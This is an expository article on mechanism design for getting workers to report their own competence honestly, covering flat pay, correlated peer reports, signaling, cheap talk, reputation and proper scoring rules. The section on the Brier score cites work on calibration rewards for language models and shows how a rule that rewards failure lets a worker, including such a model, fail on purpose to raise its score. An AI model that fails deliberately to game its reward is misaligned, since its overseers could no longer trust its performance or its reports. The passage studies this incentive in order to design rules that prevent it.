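# When honest reports of one's own competence are an equilibrium: paid reports, proper scoring rules and peer prediction

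## The problem of paying people for what they say they can do

Employers, clients and examiners often have to rely on what people say about their own ability, because those people know it best. Whether people report their ability honestly depends a good deal on what they get for the report. Mechanism design, the branch of game theory that designs rules for self-interested people with private information, can be used to work out when people will report honestly.

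Three workers do the same kind of job. Ann succeeds 90% of the time, Ben 70% and Cal 50%. Each worker knows their own success rate, but the client doesn't. So she asks each for their chance of success and announces that she will pay $100 times the answer. Honest answers would earn Ann $90, Ben $70 and Cal $50, and the client would be paying for ability, as she intended. But Cal can also say 90%, and the client can't tell him from Ann before the work begins. She needs a payment rule under which Cal earns the most by saying 50%.

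### The parties and the payment

The client is the *principal*, the party that asks for the reports, sets the payment rule and pays. Ann, Ben and Cal are the *workers* (much of the literature says agents). A worker's *competence*, written p, is the probability that the worker succeeds at the task, so Ann's p is 0.9. If the work is given a mark instead of a pass or a fail, p can stand for the expected mark. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat, 2026) uses the word in that sense. Its running example is a home exam whose takers report their own scores and can cheat freely. The *report*, r, is the competence a worker claims. If Cal, whose p is 0.5, says 0.9, his r is 0.9.

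The *payment rule*, announced beforehand, sets pay as a function of the reports and anything else the principal observes. "$100 times r" is a payment rule, and so is "$100 times r, but nothing if the job fails". Economists treat such rules as cases of a *mechanism*, Leonid Hurwicz's term for an arrangement in which participants send messages and a pre-set rule assigns an outcome to each collection of messages. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), written as background to that year's economics prize, stresses that even when the messages are plain statements of private information, nobody presumes they are true, because people tell the truth only if it is in their interest.

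The workers in these models care only about maximising their expected pay, so Cal is indifferent between $50 for certain and a 50% chance of $100.

Under *limited liability*, a common restriction on payment rules, a worker can lose the reward but the principal cannot fine him. If Cal claims 0.9 and the principal discovers that the claim is false, she may withhold the $90 but cannot take any more from him. Meir and colleagues write the lowest permitted payment as −ξ, so limited liability is the case ξ = 0. A larger ξ lets the principal fine a worker up to that amount if his claim turns out false.

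### Equilibrium and dominance

If the others' reports affect Cal's pay, his best report depends on what he expects them to say. The standard way to handle this is with a *Nash equilibrium*, a concept from Nash's *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950). It is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no one gains by deviating alone. Holt and Roth offer a quick test in *The Nash equilibrium* (2004), which is to imagine that all the players announce their strategies at the same moment. In equilibrium, nobody would want to reconsider. If Ann, Ben and Cal read out their reports together and Cal then wishes he had said something else, they were not in equilibrium.

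But Ann does not know Ben's competence. Nash's original game did not allow for this kind of ignorance, and John Harsanyi later extended it to do so. In a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium* each worker knows his or her own p, has beliefs about everyone else's, and maximises expected pay given those beliefs and the others' strategies. If Ann thinks that Ben's p is as likely to be 0.5 as 0.7, she judges each possible report by its average pay across the two cases. A strategy is a rule that gives a report for every competence the worker might have had, such as "say p" or "say 1 whatever p is". Honest reporting is an equilibrium when "say p" is the best rule for each worker, provided the others follow it too.

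A *dominant strategy* is best for a worker whatever the others do. If Ann's pay depends only on her own report and her own work, her best strategy is dominant, because nothing Ben or Cal does affects her pay. Once one worker's pay depends on another's report, a strategy can be part of an equilibrium without being dominant.

Suppose Ann and Ben have worked side by side for years and know each other's figures. The principal asks each of them for both figures and pays them $80 apiece if their answers match, and nothing otherwise. If Ben answers honestly, with 0.9 for Ann and 0.7 for himself, Ann does best to answer honestly too. The same holds for Ben, so honesty is an equilibrium. It is not a dominant strategy, because if Ben reports 1 for both of them, Ann does best to do the same. Reporting 1 for both is therefore a second equilibrium, and it pays them as much as the honest one. A principal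 who shows that honesty is an equilibrium of her rule has shown that workers who are already honest have no reason to stop, but not that workers will be honest in the first place.

Economists call a rule *incentive-compatible* when telling the truth is an equilibrium under it (Hurwicz's own definition required truth-telling to be a dominant strategy). The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences warns that such a rule can also have other equilibria. Its example is the double auction, in which a buyer and a seller each name a price and, if the buyer's is higher, trade at a price between the two. Theorists have found that this auction has uncountably many equilibria, with gains from trade ranging from zero to the most that any incentive-compatible rule could achieve.

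One might hope that dominance would settle the matter, but "best" allows ties. Brown, Park and Velez (2026), in *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms*, study a principal with two workers, each either an expert or a beginner. Self-declared experts get a high salary and self-declared beginners a low one. If only one worker claims to be an expert, that worker does all of a delicate task and the other does the routine one; if the claims are the same, they share both. Delicate work is a burden to a beginner, and the high salary exactly makes up for it. A beginner's payoffs then come out like this:

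| | Other worker says "beginner" | Other worker says "expert" |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner says "beginner" | 2 | 4 |
| Beginner says "expert" | 2 | 4 |

The two rows are identical, so telling the truth and lying are both weakly dominant for a beginner. But a beginner's claim does affect the other worker's payoff. Two honest beginners get 2 each, while two beginners who both claim to be experts get 4 each. An expert does strictly better by telling the truth, but an expert paired with a beginner gains if the beginner lies, because the two then share the delicate work. There is therefore a second equilibrium in dominant strategies, in which everyone claims to be an expert, and the workers prefer it. Building on an example that Repullo published in 1985, Brown and colleagues show that no redesign stops the workers' preferred outcome from being an equilibrium if the principal wants the honest outcome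 to be an equilibrium whatever the workers believe about each other.

They also tested the game in an experiment with 159 subjects at Texas A&M University. When the choices carried neutral labels, beginners took the truthful option about 20 per cent of the time. When they had to type out "I am a beginner" or "I am an expert", they told the truth 65 per cent of the time. Many people therefore dislike telling an outright lie, unlike the workers in the models, who care only about money. Even so, beginners who had to type a statement lied about a third of the time.

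Honest reporting can also be the only Nash equilibrium without being a dominant strategy. Meir and colleagues describe a scheme with this property for the unusual case in which the principal knows exactly how many workers there are at each level of competence, but not which worker is which. Under this scheme, a worker may do better by lying if others lie.

The principal can achieve as much by considering only honest equilibria as she could by letting everyone exaggerate and marking the numbers down. This follows from the *revelation principle*, which holds that an honest equilibrium can reproduce the outcome of any other. Suppose that under some rule the workers settle on adding 0.1 to their true figures, so that Cal says 0.6, Ben 0.8 and Ann 1. The principal can instead announce that she will add the 0.1 herself and then apply the old rule. Cal now does best to say 0.5, because that gets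 him what 0.6 got him before, and any other number gets him what he would have got from a report he had already rejected. The new rule, like the old one, may still have other equilibria besides the one she intended.

### Two reasons for a wrong number

Meir and colleagues sort the research on honest reporting by why people give false reports. Some people do not care how the principal uses their reports, but may still report badly because they lack the information or because getting it takes effort. Faltings (2023), in *Game-theoretic Mechanisms for Eliciting Accurate Information*, gives the example of a pollution map built from privately owned sensors. The owners gain nothing from a high or low reading, but they have little motive to maintain the sensors. People who label data for pay are in much the same position, since they want to spend as little effort as possible on each item.

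The solution for these people is to reward accuracy enough to justify the effort. The best-known tools in the field were developed mainly for this case. Proper scoring rules pay for a probability forecast so that stating one's true belief brings the highest expected pay. Peer prediction pays for a report according to how it relates to other people's reports. The Bayesian truth serum, a related method, also asks people to predict what others will answer.

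Other people have a stake in the answer they give. Faltings mentions internet customers who can collect compensation by reporting that their connection was worse than their contract promised. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) mentions a stake that need not involve money, that of people who supply data for a regression and want the fitted line to pass close to their own point. Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023), in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, imagine a city that asks climate scientists about the risk of a hurricane before deciding how much to spend on flood barriers. A scientist with ties to a construction company may overstate the risk, and one who owns property near the planned barrier may understate it. In their model, an adviser receives C × A on top of any fee, where A is the amount the city spends and C measures the adviser's interest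 in that spending, positive or negative. The standard account of paying for beliefs has no such term, and Wüthrich and colleagues point out that the adviser's interest may outweigh the fee's incentive to be honest.

Cal is one of the people with a stake in what they report. He already knows his p, but reporting 0.9 pays him $40 more than reporting 0.5. Meir and colleagues put their exam-takers in the same class, as people with "very clear incentives to inflate their reported scores". Cal's case is more awkward than the climate scientist's because his stake comes from the payment rule itself, while the scientist's comes from outside and the city's fee can counteract it. The principal wants to pay able workers more, and as long as she judges ability by what they say, she rewards exaggeration. If a high report also wins Cal the job, he has a further reason to inflate it.

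So we can't assume that tools built for indifferent reporters will work for Cal. A small bonus for accuracy may be enough for a sensor owner who only needs a reason to clean the sensor, but far too little for someone with $40 at stake. The two groups are also less distinct in practice than in theory. A real Cal might have only a rough idea of his own success rate and also want to exaggerate it, in which case both reasons apply at once. Models of competence reports, including those of Meir and colleagues and of Brown and colleagues, generally assume that he knows his success rate.

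### What the principal can see

The principal's payment rule can depend only on things she observes. She cannot promise to pay Cal less "if his p is really 0.5" unless she has some way to learn that it is. The payment rules available to her therefore depend on what she observes besides the reports.

| Besides the report, the principal sees | In Cal's case | Cal's pay can depend on |
|---|---|---|
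| Nothing | He says 0.9 and she pays | r alone |
| The outcome | The job succeeds or fails | r and the outcome |
| An audit result | She tests him under supervision | r and the test result |
| Peers' reports | Ann and Ben answer too | r and what Ann and Ben say |

Observing an outcome costs the principal nothing extra, but the outcome comes late and is weak evidence by itself. Cal succeeds half the time and Ann sometimes fails, so the principal cannot tell from one outcome whether a worker is like Ann or like Cal. If Cal never gets the job, there is no outcome to observe.

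An *audit* is a deliberate check by the principal, such as calling a student in to retake the home exam in class. Meir and colleagues distinguish an exact audit, which returns p, from a noisy one, which returns a score that equals p only on average. A noisy audit of Ann may well return a score below 0.9 even though she told the truth. Audits also take time and money, so the principal wants to make few of them. She has to decide whom to audit after hearing everyone's claims.

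Sometimes the principal can have neither. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) gives the example of a survey that asks people about their own involvement in crime, where the truth is hard to get at. Frongillo and Waggoner explain in *Recent Trends in Information Elicitation* (2024) that a principal who cannot observe the outcome can still compare the reports with one another. Faltings notes that this works when different people observe the same thing or related things, as when two sensors on one street measure the same air. But Ann's success rate may not be much evidence about Cal's, so a principal who hopes to check Cal against his peers has to find something they know that bears on his p.

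## Payment that depends on the report alone

Suppose the principal sees only the report. She announces a payment w(r) for each report r, and a worker who cares only about pay picks the report with the highest payment. If she wants every worker to be honest, she has to pay the same for every report.

Suppose the payment w(r) depends only on the report r. For honest reporting to be an equilibrium, Cal, whose competence is 0.5, must not gain by claiming 0.9, so w(0.5) ≥ w(0.9). Ann, whose competence is 0.9, must not gain by claiming 0.5, so w(0.9) ≥ w(0.5). Both inequalities can hold only if w(0.5) = w(0.9). The same argument works for any two competences p and p′ that a worker might have, so w is constant across all of them. It also covers random payments if w(r) is the average payment. Ann's inequality matters, even though understatement is rarely a concern, because without it the principal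 could deter Cal from overstating by paying less for high claims.

Flat pay gives Cal no reason either to lie or to tell the truth. Honesty is only weakly optimal, and every combination of reports is a Nash equilibrium, including the one in which everybody claims 1. Meir and colleagues call this kind of rule Pay-All. They require that an honest worker never gets less than her competence, so Pay-All gives everyone the top grade of 1. This costs $300 for Ann, Ben and Cal, compared with $210 if they reported honestly and were each paid $100 times r. Without the requirement, the principal could pay them $70 each, for a total of $210, but Ann would get $20 too little and Cal $20 too much.

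Indifferent workers might still convey something useful. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, study senders whose preferences do not depend on what they know, such as salespeople on commission. The receiver announces no payment rule and acts on what she hears. In equilibrium every message the sender uses must bring the same payoff, much as under flat pay, yet the messages can be informative. In one example, a think tank knows which of two reforms is good. Reform 2 is worth 2 to it, reform 1 is worth 1, and no reform is worth nothing. The lawmaker initially thinks either reform equally likely to be the good one, and will pass one only if she is at least 75 per cent sure of it. The think tank always recommends reform 2 when that is the good one, and also a third of the time when reform 1 is. A recommendation of reform 1 is therefore always correct, and she follows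 it. A recommendation of reform 2 leaves her exactly 75 per cent sure, and she follows it half the time. Either recommendation gives the think tank an expected payoff of 1.

This kind of honesty is fragile. Barton (2024), in *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences*, points out that a sender who doesn't care about the truth can always get the same payoff by picking messages at random, so an informative strategy is never strictly best. Barton shows that small private quirks in the sender's preferences can therefore destroy any informative equilibrium. If Cal gets even a little pleasure from sounding able, that pleasure determines what he reports under flat pay. A slight dislike of lying, which Brown and colleagues found in their subjects, would instead favor an honest report.

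### When pay also depends on other workers' reports

Suppose Ann and Cal split $100 in proportion to their reports. Honest reports give Ann $64.30 and Cal $35.70. If Ann stays honest, Cal can get $50 by claiming 0.9 and $52.60 by claiming 1. Each person's share rises with their own claim, whatever positive number the other reports, so the only equilibrium is for both to claim 1 and get $50 each. If Ben joins them, honest reports give Ann $42.90, Ben $33.30 and Cal $23.80. In equilibrium each gets $33.30, so Cal's gain comes entirely from Ann. The principal spends $100 either way, but in equilibrium she learns nothing from the reports.

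The formula for Cal's share doesn't include his true competence, so he and Ann face the same choice. More elaborate rules have the same problem if the workers' competences are statistically independent, meaning that Cal can't infer anything about Ann's or Ben's p from his own. Let w(r, s) be Cal's pay when he reports r and the others report s. He doesn't know s, so he judges each r by its average pay, W(r). Under independence, the probabilities he assigns to s don't depend on his own p, so W depends only on r. The two inequalities then apply to W, so W must be constant in an honest equilibrium. Cal's actual pay can still vary with Ann's and Ben's reports, but he can't expect to earn more by being better at the job.

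The argument fails if competences are correlated. Suppose two workers trained at the same place. Each is equally likely to have a competence of 0.9 or 0.5, and their competences match 60 per cent of the time. The principal wants to pay $90 for 0.9 and $50 for 0.5. She pays a flat $50 for a claim of 0.5. For a claim of 0.9, she pays $170 if the colleague also claims 0.9 and fines the worker $30 if the colleague claims 0.5. If the colleague is honest, an honest worker at 0.9 expects 0.6 × 170 − 0.4 × 30 = $90. A worker at 0.5 who claims 0.9 expects 0.4 × 170 − 0.6 × 30 = $50, the same as he gets by being honest. Raising the $170 payment and the $30 fine by the same small amount would make honesty strictly better for him.

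*Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (Cremer and McLean, 1988) worked out when a seller can use what bidders know about each other to earn as much as if she knew every bidder's valuation. *Detectability, Duality, and Surplus Extraction* (2019) reviews this work and explains that even an arbitrarily small correlation is typically enough. But the payments and fines must grow as the correlation shrinks. If the two workers match only 51 per cent of the time, the principal has to pay $1,070 for a match and charge a fine of $930 for a mismatch.

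Limited liability rules out those fines. *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003) reports that Robert proved the result then fails, and that it also fails if the bidders are risk-averse. In the example with 60 per cent matching, the best the principal can do without fines is to pay $150 for a match and nothing for a mismatch. A worker at 0.5 then expects $60 from claiming 0.9, so the principal has to pay him $60 to report truthfully. With 51 per cent matching she has to pay him about $86, which is nearly flat pay again. The original rule also has a second equilibrium, in which both workers claim 0.9 whatever their competence and collect $170 each. Peer prediction relies on the same kind of correlation and has such equilibria too.

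With more than two levels of competence, correlation alone may not be enough. *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (2018) gives a sufficient condition called convex independence, under which no type's beliefs about the others are a weighted average of other types' beliefs. The condition fails if the worker might also be like Ben, at 0.7, who gives his colleague a 50 per cent chance of being at 0.9. A worker like Ann would say 60 per cent and one like Cal 40, so Ben's belief is midway between theirs. If the principal wants to pay Ben $80 on average for claiming 0.7, the expected payments to Ann and Cal for the same claim must also average $80. Ann's $90 and Cal's $50 average only $70, so at least one of them would expect to earn more by falsely claiming 0.7 and will do so.

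### Costs that depend on true competence

Correlation helps because the same claim is worth different amounts to Ann and to Cal. Let V(r, p) be what a worker of competence p expects to gain from reporting r, after any costs. Honesty requires V(p, p) ≥ V(p′, p) and V(p′, p′) ≥ V(p, p′), and adding the two gives

V(p, p) − V(p′, p) ≥ V(p, p′) − V(p′, p′).

Claiming p instead of p′ must be worth at least as much to a worker whose true competence is p as to one whose true competence is p′. If true competence has no effect on V, the change is worth the same to both workers, and the original inequalities then require V to be the same for every report. So a principal who wants to pay abler workers more needs either the pay or the cost of reporting to depend on true competence. If pay depends on the report alone, the cost must vary with true competence. The extra pay for claiming 0.9 must then be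 at least Ann's extra cost of making that claim and at most Cal's.

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, applied this idea to education. Suppose that the principal pays $90 to workers with a certificate and $50 to the rest, and that each hour of study for it costs Ann $2 in effort and Cal, who finds it harder, $4. The certificate raises pay by $40, so if it takes h hours, Ann loses nothing by earning it when 2h ≤ 40, and Cal gains nothing when 4h ≥ 40. If it takes between 10 and 20 hours, Ann will therefore earn it and Cal will not. This result relies on the *single-crossing condition*, the assumption that each further unit of the signal costs the abler worker less. If an hour cost both workers the same, no certificate could make Ann strictly willing and Cal strictly unwilling.

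The course doesn't have to teach anything useful, and if it doesn't, the studying is wasted. Even the 10-hour certificate costs Ann $20 and leaves her with $70. If half the workers are like Ann and half are like Cal, flat pay at the average would also give Ann $70, and it would leave Cal $20 better off.

*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) models a setting in which every type of sender wants the receiver to cooperate. Free messages then convey no information, but even an arbitrarily small single-crossing cost, which differs by sender type, makes them partly informative.

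Lying can also be costly in itself. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, mentions random audits, the time a manager spends "cooking the numbers", and plain dislike of lying. His principal announces no payment rule, but hears a claim r and forms her best estimate, a, of the worker's competence. In his worked example p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the worker's payoff is

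−(a − p − b)² − k(r − p)².

The worker would like the principal to overrate him by b, and k sets the cost of lying. Exact honesty is impossible here, because the cost grows with the square of the lie, so the gain from seeming slightly better outweighs the cost of a very small lie. Workers therefore inflate their claims, and the principal, who expects this, marks the claims down.

With b = 1, every worker wants the highest possible estimate. If k = 10, Cal claims about 0.6 and Ben about 0.8, and the principal correctly infers 0.5 and 0.7. If Cal honestly claimed 0.5, she would take it to mean 0.4, so he exaggerates. When lying had no cost, she could restore honesty by promising to add the 0.1 herself. That fails here because an honest claim carries no lying cost, and this cost was what kept Cal from claiming more.

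Near the top of the scale the workers run out of numbers. Everyone above about 0.84, Ann included, claims 1, and the principal can't tell them apart. Kartik proves that some bunching of this kind is unavoidable in the example however large k is. A worker who does reveal his p makes the claim r that solves

e^(−kr/b) = 1 − (k/b)(r − p),

and r reaches 1 when p is 1 − (b/k)(1 − e^(−k/b)), which is 0.9 for these numbers. Nobody above that point can separate himself from the rest, and in equilibrium the bunching starts lower still. As k grows, claims approach the truth. In the other direction, Kartik finds an equilibrium in which everyone claims 1 whenever b ≥ k + 1/4, so with b = 1 a k of 0.75 or less is too small to reveal anything.

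If the cost is proportional to the size of the lie, even a small exaggeration has a real price, and exact honesty becomes possible. Li and Qiu (2026), in *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation*, study a principal who has a limited number of items to give out, such as research grants or public contracts. Among their examples are firms that set up shell companies to create "paper capacity". An applicant of competence p who sends a signal s above p pays η(s − p), while understating is free. Let U(p) be an applicant's expected payoff. The key constraint is

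0 ≤ U′(p) ≤ η,

so the payoff can't rise faster with competence than the cost of faking that competence. If it did, a slightly less able applicant would fake the difference. Applied to the client's original offer of $100 times r, this means that honesty would be an equilibrium if every 0.1 of exaggeration cost the worker at least $10.

Competition can make the payoff too steep. In one of Li and Qiu's examples, two applicants compete for one item, η is 1, and the chance that a rival's competence is below p is p². If the highest signal wins and everyone is honest, an applicant with competence p wins with probability p². The slope of p² is 2p, which exceeds η once p is above 0.5. Cal therefore stays honest, but in equilibrium Ben signals 0.74 and Ann 1.06. Ann wins 81 per cent of the time and spends 16 per cent of the item's value on inflating her signal. All this spending is wasted, because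 the applicants rank in the same order as they would if everyone were honest.

The principal can prevent the waste by giving the item partly at random, so that the chance of winning rises with the signal no faster than η. In Li and Qiu's model, the principal cares about both matching items to the ablest applicants and the applicants' payoffs. They prove that, where honest signals and strict ranking conflict, her best rule either randomises enough to remove the inflation completely over a range of competence or ranks applicants strictly there and accepts all the resulting waste.

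### Partly shared interests

Free claims can also be informative if the worker does not want the principal to overrate him too much. Suppose she uses the report to choose how hard a task to give Cal. He would like one slightly harder than suits him, because it looks good, but not one he is likely to fail. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that in equilibrium a worker like this reveals only which of several intervals his competence lies in.

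The size of the intervals follows from Kartik's example with the lying cost removed. If two intervals meet at t, the principal sets difficulty at t/2 for workers who claim the lower interval and (1 + t)/2 for those who claim the upper one. A worker at t, whose ideal difficulty is t + b, must be indifferent between the two claims, so t + b must lie halfway between the two difficulties. That gives t = 1/2 − 2b, which is positive only if b < 1/4. Otherwise, the only equilibrium is uninformative. With more intervals, each is 4b longer than the one below it, so the ablest workers' claims are the least precise.

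Even a small conflict of interest makes reports much less detailed. With b = 0.02 there can be at most five intervals, which meet at 0.04, 0.16, 0.36 and 0.64. Cal falls in the fourth, and the principal can't tell Ann from Ben. The three workers all fall in different intervals only when b is down to about 0.01, which allows seven. Under the original offer of $100 times r, Cal always wants a higher estimate, so his interests are much too far from the principal's for free claims to work.

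Equilibria with fewer intervals also always exist, down to the uninformative one. Valsecchi (2018) observes in *Learning from Experts* that a principal who expects to learn little will learn little. Crawford and Sobel show that, before the worker learns his competence, both sides would prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct one.

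### Reputation

People can also show how able they are without making any claim about it. For example, investors judge a stock analyst by comparing the analyst's published forecasts with what happens. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) shows that the wish to look accurate usually doesn't keep an analyst honest.

Their simplest case has two possible outcomes, such as a share price rising or falling. The analyst sees a private signal that is right with probability (1 + t)/2, where t is the analyst's ability, which neither side knows. If investors expect honest forecasts, a correct one raises their opinion and a wrong one lowers it, so the analyst wants to be right. Let q be the chance of a rise before anyone sees a signal, and E[t] the average ability. Honest forecasting is an equilibrium only if

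(1 − E[t])/2 ≤ q ≤ (1 + E[t])/2.

If signals are right 70 per cent of the time on average, q has to lie between 0.3 and 0.7. If everyone instead gives the share an 80 per cent chance of rising, an analyst whose signal points down still thinks a rise is 63 per cent likely, and so forecasts a rise.

When signals vary continuously, Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that full honesty is impossible except in degenerate cases. In their companion model, in *Professional Advice* (2002), experts never use more than two different messages in equilibrium, however many are available. These evaluators observe the outcome, but they don't commit in advance to a reward for each combination of forecast and outcome. Instead, they infer the expert's ability from the evidence, and the expert tailors the forecast to influence that inference.

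Experts who know their own ability, as Ann and Cal do, still shade their reports towards what the evaluator already believes if she expects to hear the raw signal, though the ablest do so least. But if she expects their overall estimate, they exaggerate, because abler experts tend to hold more extreme views. Ottaviani and Sørensen's examples with known ability always have at least one informative equilibrium.

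Laboratory subjects have been more honest than the theory predicts. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, an experiment on reputational reporting, a large share of reports were truthful even when the truth was not the best response. Subjects playing evaluators overreacted to accuracy, apparently because they mistook accurate reports for truthful ones. This mistake weakened the reporters' incentive to misreport, so the evaluators learned more than they otherwise would have.

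## Scoring a forecast of one's own success

The client can commit in advance to a payment for each combination of report and outcome, which the investors who judge an analyst by results don't do. She lets each worker do a job, sees whether it succeeds, and pays accordingly. Cal's report is then a forecast of his own success. Let s = 1 if the job succeeds and s = 0 if it fails.

Tying pay to the outcome does not by itself make honesty the best strategy. Suppose the client pays $100 times r if the job succeeds and nothing if it fails. Cal, who has a one-half chance of success, expects $25 if he is honest and $50 if he claims 1. Ann and Ben also do best to claim 1, because a higher claim raises their pay after a success and does not change it after a failure.

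She therefore has to charge for high claims that end in failure. One rule that does this pays, in units of $100,

2rs − r².

A worker who claims r gets 2r − r² after a success and loses r² after a failure. If his competence is p, he expects 2rp − r², which is the same as

p² − (r − p)².

The worker can't change p². The other term penalizes misreporting and is zero only when r = p. Honesty is therefore strictly best, and it is a dominant strategy because no other worker's report enters the formula.

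| | Pay after success, if honest | Pay after failure, if honest | Expected pay, if honest | Expected pay from claiming 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann (0.9) | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Ben (0.7) | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Cal (0.5) | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

By claiming 0.9, Cal loses 0.16, or $16 of the $25 he could have expected.

*A Penny for Your Thoughts* (Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele, 2014), a survey of ways to elicit beliefs, explains this rule as a purchase at a rising price. Cal can buy tickets that pay $1 each if his job succeeds. The price starts at zero and rises a cent at a time, and he buys two tickets at each price until he chooses to stop. If he stops at a price of r dollars, he has bought 200r tickets for about $100r² in total, so his winnings minus his costs are about $100 times the score. Each ticket is worth 50 cents to him, so he should stop when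 the price reaches 50 cents. If he claims 0.9, he keeps buying tickets at up to 90 cents each, which is more than they are worth to him.

The rule also works for jobs that earn a mark between 0 and 1. If the mark replaces s, the best report is the expected mark.

### Which rules are proper

A *scoring rule* is a function S(r, s) that gives the payment for each report r and outcome s. It is *proper* if reporting the true belief maximizes the forecaster's expected payment, and *strictly proper* if every other report gives a lower expected payment. Paying $100r after a success is a scoring rule, but it is not proper.

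There are infinitely many strictly proper rules, and a single theorem describes them all. Let G(p) be what an honest worker of competence p expects to earn. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, which appeared in a journal in 2007, show that, apart from some technical exceptions, a rule for yes-or-no outcomes is strictly proper exactly when G is strictly convex and

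S(r, 1) = G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r),

S(r, 0) = G(r) − rG′(r),

where G′ is the slope of G. Setting G(p) = p² gives 2r − r² after a success and −r² after a failure, which is the rule above.

Each report entitles the worker to one amount if he succeeds and another if he fails. Plotted against p, his expected pay from that report is a straight line from the failure payment at p = 0 to the success payment at p = 1. The formulas make this line the tangent to the curve G at r. A strictly convex curve lies above each of its tangents except where they touch, so a worker of competence p expects the most from the tangent at p, which he gets by reporting p. Conversely, under any proper rule, an honest worker gets the highest line available at his p. His expected pay is therefore convex in p, because the upper edge of a set of straight lines is always convex.

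McCarthy stated a version of this result for finitely many outcomes in 1956, and Savage developed it in 1971. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), Gneiting and Raftery gave the first complete characterisation.

The gap between the curve and the tangent is the expected pay a worker loses by misreporting. With G(p) = p² it is (r − p)², so overstating by 0.1 loses as much as understating by 0.1. The logarithmic rule, another common choice, uses a different curve and pays ln r after a success and ln(1 − r) after a failure. It is strictly proper, but a worker who claims 1 and fails loses an infinite amount. Schlag and colleagues note that experimenters have to truncate the rule, and that the truncated rule is no longer strictly proper.

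Convexity also gives workers a reason to find out how good they are. Suppose a worker thinks his competence is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5. His best report is 0.7, and he expects to earn 0.49. If he learns his competence before he reports, he expects to earn either 0.81 or 0.25, for an average of 0.53. He should therefore be willing to pay up to 0.04 for a practice test that tells him which it is. Frongillo and Waggoner explain that much recent work is on finding the proper rule that best motivates people to gather information.

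The slope of G has a meaning of its own. Subtracting the second formula from the first gives

G′(p) = S(p, 1) − S(p, 0),

so the slope is the difference between pay for success and pay for failure. The principal can pay abler workers more only by making them bear some risk on the outcome.

The borderline case is the straight line G(p) = p, which pays $100 for a success and nothing for a failure, whatever the worker reports. On average Ann gets $90, Ben $70 and Cal $50, exactly what the client wanted to pay. But the workers have no reason to report honestly, since their reports don't affect their pay. If the client can see the outcome and only wants to pay for ability, she doesn't need reports. She needs a strictly proper rule if she also wants to know each worker's probability of success, perhaps to decide how much to rely on each job before the result is in.

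### When failing pays

Weather forecasters have long used a more symmetric score, which Brier proposed in 1950. One version of it pays

1 − (r − s)².

Like the earlier rule, it is strictly proper, and a misreport costs (r − p)². But s² = s when s is 0 or 1, so it can also be written as

2rs − r² + (1 − s).

This rule is the earlier one plus a bonus of 1 for failing. The bonus does no harm when the forecast is about rain, which the forecaster can't stop, but a worker can spoil his own job. Ann expects 0.91 from honest work, Ben 0.79 and Cal 0.75, but any of them can get the maximum of 1 by reporting 0 and failing on purpose. Even without sabotage, the rule pays the wrong people, since a worker who succeeds only 10% of the time expects 0.91, as much as Ann.

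Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) work out how to prevent this in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. They study language models, but the mathematics applies to any worker who can choose to fail. Besides propriety, they require that a higher claim pay more after a success and less after a failure, and that an honest worker's expected pay rise with competence. Any strictly proper rule meets the first requirement, but the second must be checked separately. Expected pay rises with competence when G slopes upwards, which means that success pays more than failure. Since the slope of a convex curve never falls, the principal only has to check that a worker who claims 0 gets at least as much for succeeding as for failing. The rule 2rs − r² passes because it pays 0 in both cases, while the symmetric rule fails because it pays 0 for success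 and 1 for failure.

She can also combine a bonus for success with a penalty for inaccuracy, paying s − k(r − s)². With k = 1 this is 2rs − r² again. Tan and colleagues show that the combination is safe only if k is at most 1. With k = 2, an honest worker expects to earn p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 0.5. Reporting 0 and failing on purpose pays 0. Ben would still do the job properly, Cal would be indifferent, and anyone less able than Cal would do better to fail.

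### Pay below zero

Under 2rs − r², Ann owes the client $81 if she honestly claims 0.9 and then fails. Limited liability rules that out. The simplest remedy is to add $100 to every payment, which doesn't change how much each misreport costs. Ann, Ben and Cal then expect $181, $149 and $125, so the client expects to pay $455 instead of $155. Halving these payments cuts the expected total to $227.50, but Cal then loses only $8 on average by claiming 0.9.

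No rule avoids this problem completely. Pay after a failure has to fall as the claim rises, because otherwise workers would gain by overstating their chances. If pay can't be negative, the client therefore has to pay something even to a worker who claims a zero chance of success and then fails.

The amount can be small, though. Suppose the client pays $100 for a success plus $10 times the symmetric score, or

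100s + 10[1 − (r − s)²]

in dollars. No payment is negative, and the large bonus for success makes deliberate failure a bad idea. Ann expects $99.10, Ben $77.90 and Cal $57.50. Each gets at least $100 times p on average, so the rule meets the requirement that Meir and colleagues impose, at a total cost of $234.50. Without outcomes, that requirement forced the client to pay everyone $100, or $300 in all. By shrinking the $10 she can bring the total as close as she likes to $210.

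However, Cal now loses only $1.60 by claiming 0.9. That is enough if he has nothing to gain by it.

### A stake outside the score

Suppose other clients will see the reports, and each extra 0.1 of claimed competence brings a worker $10 of future business. More generally, let b be the outside benefit per unit of claimed competence, here $100, and let the client pay k times the score 2rs − r². A worker of competence p expects

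k[p² − (r − p)²] + br.

Raising r slightly changes this at the rate −2k(r − p) + b. Setting the rate to zero gives the best report:

r = p + b/(2k).

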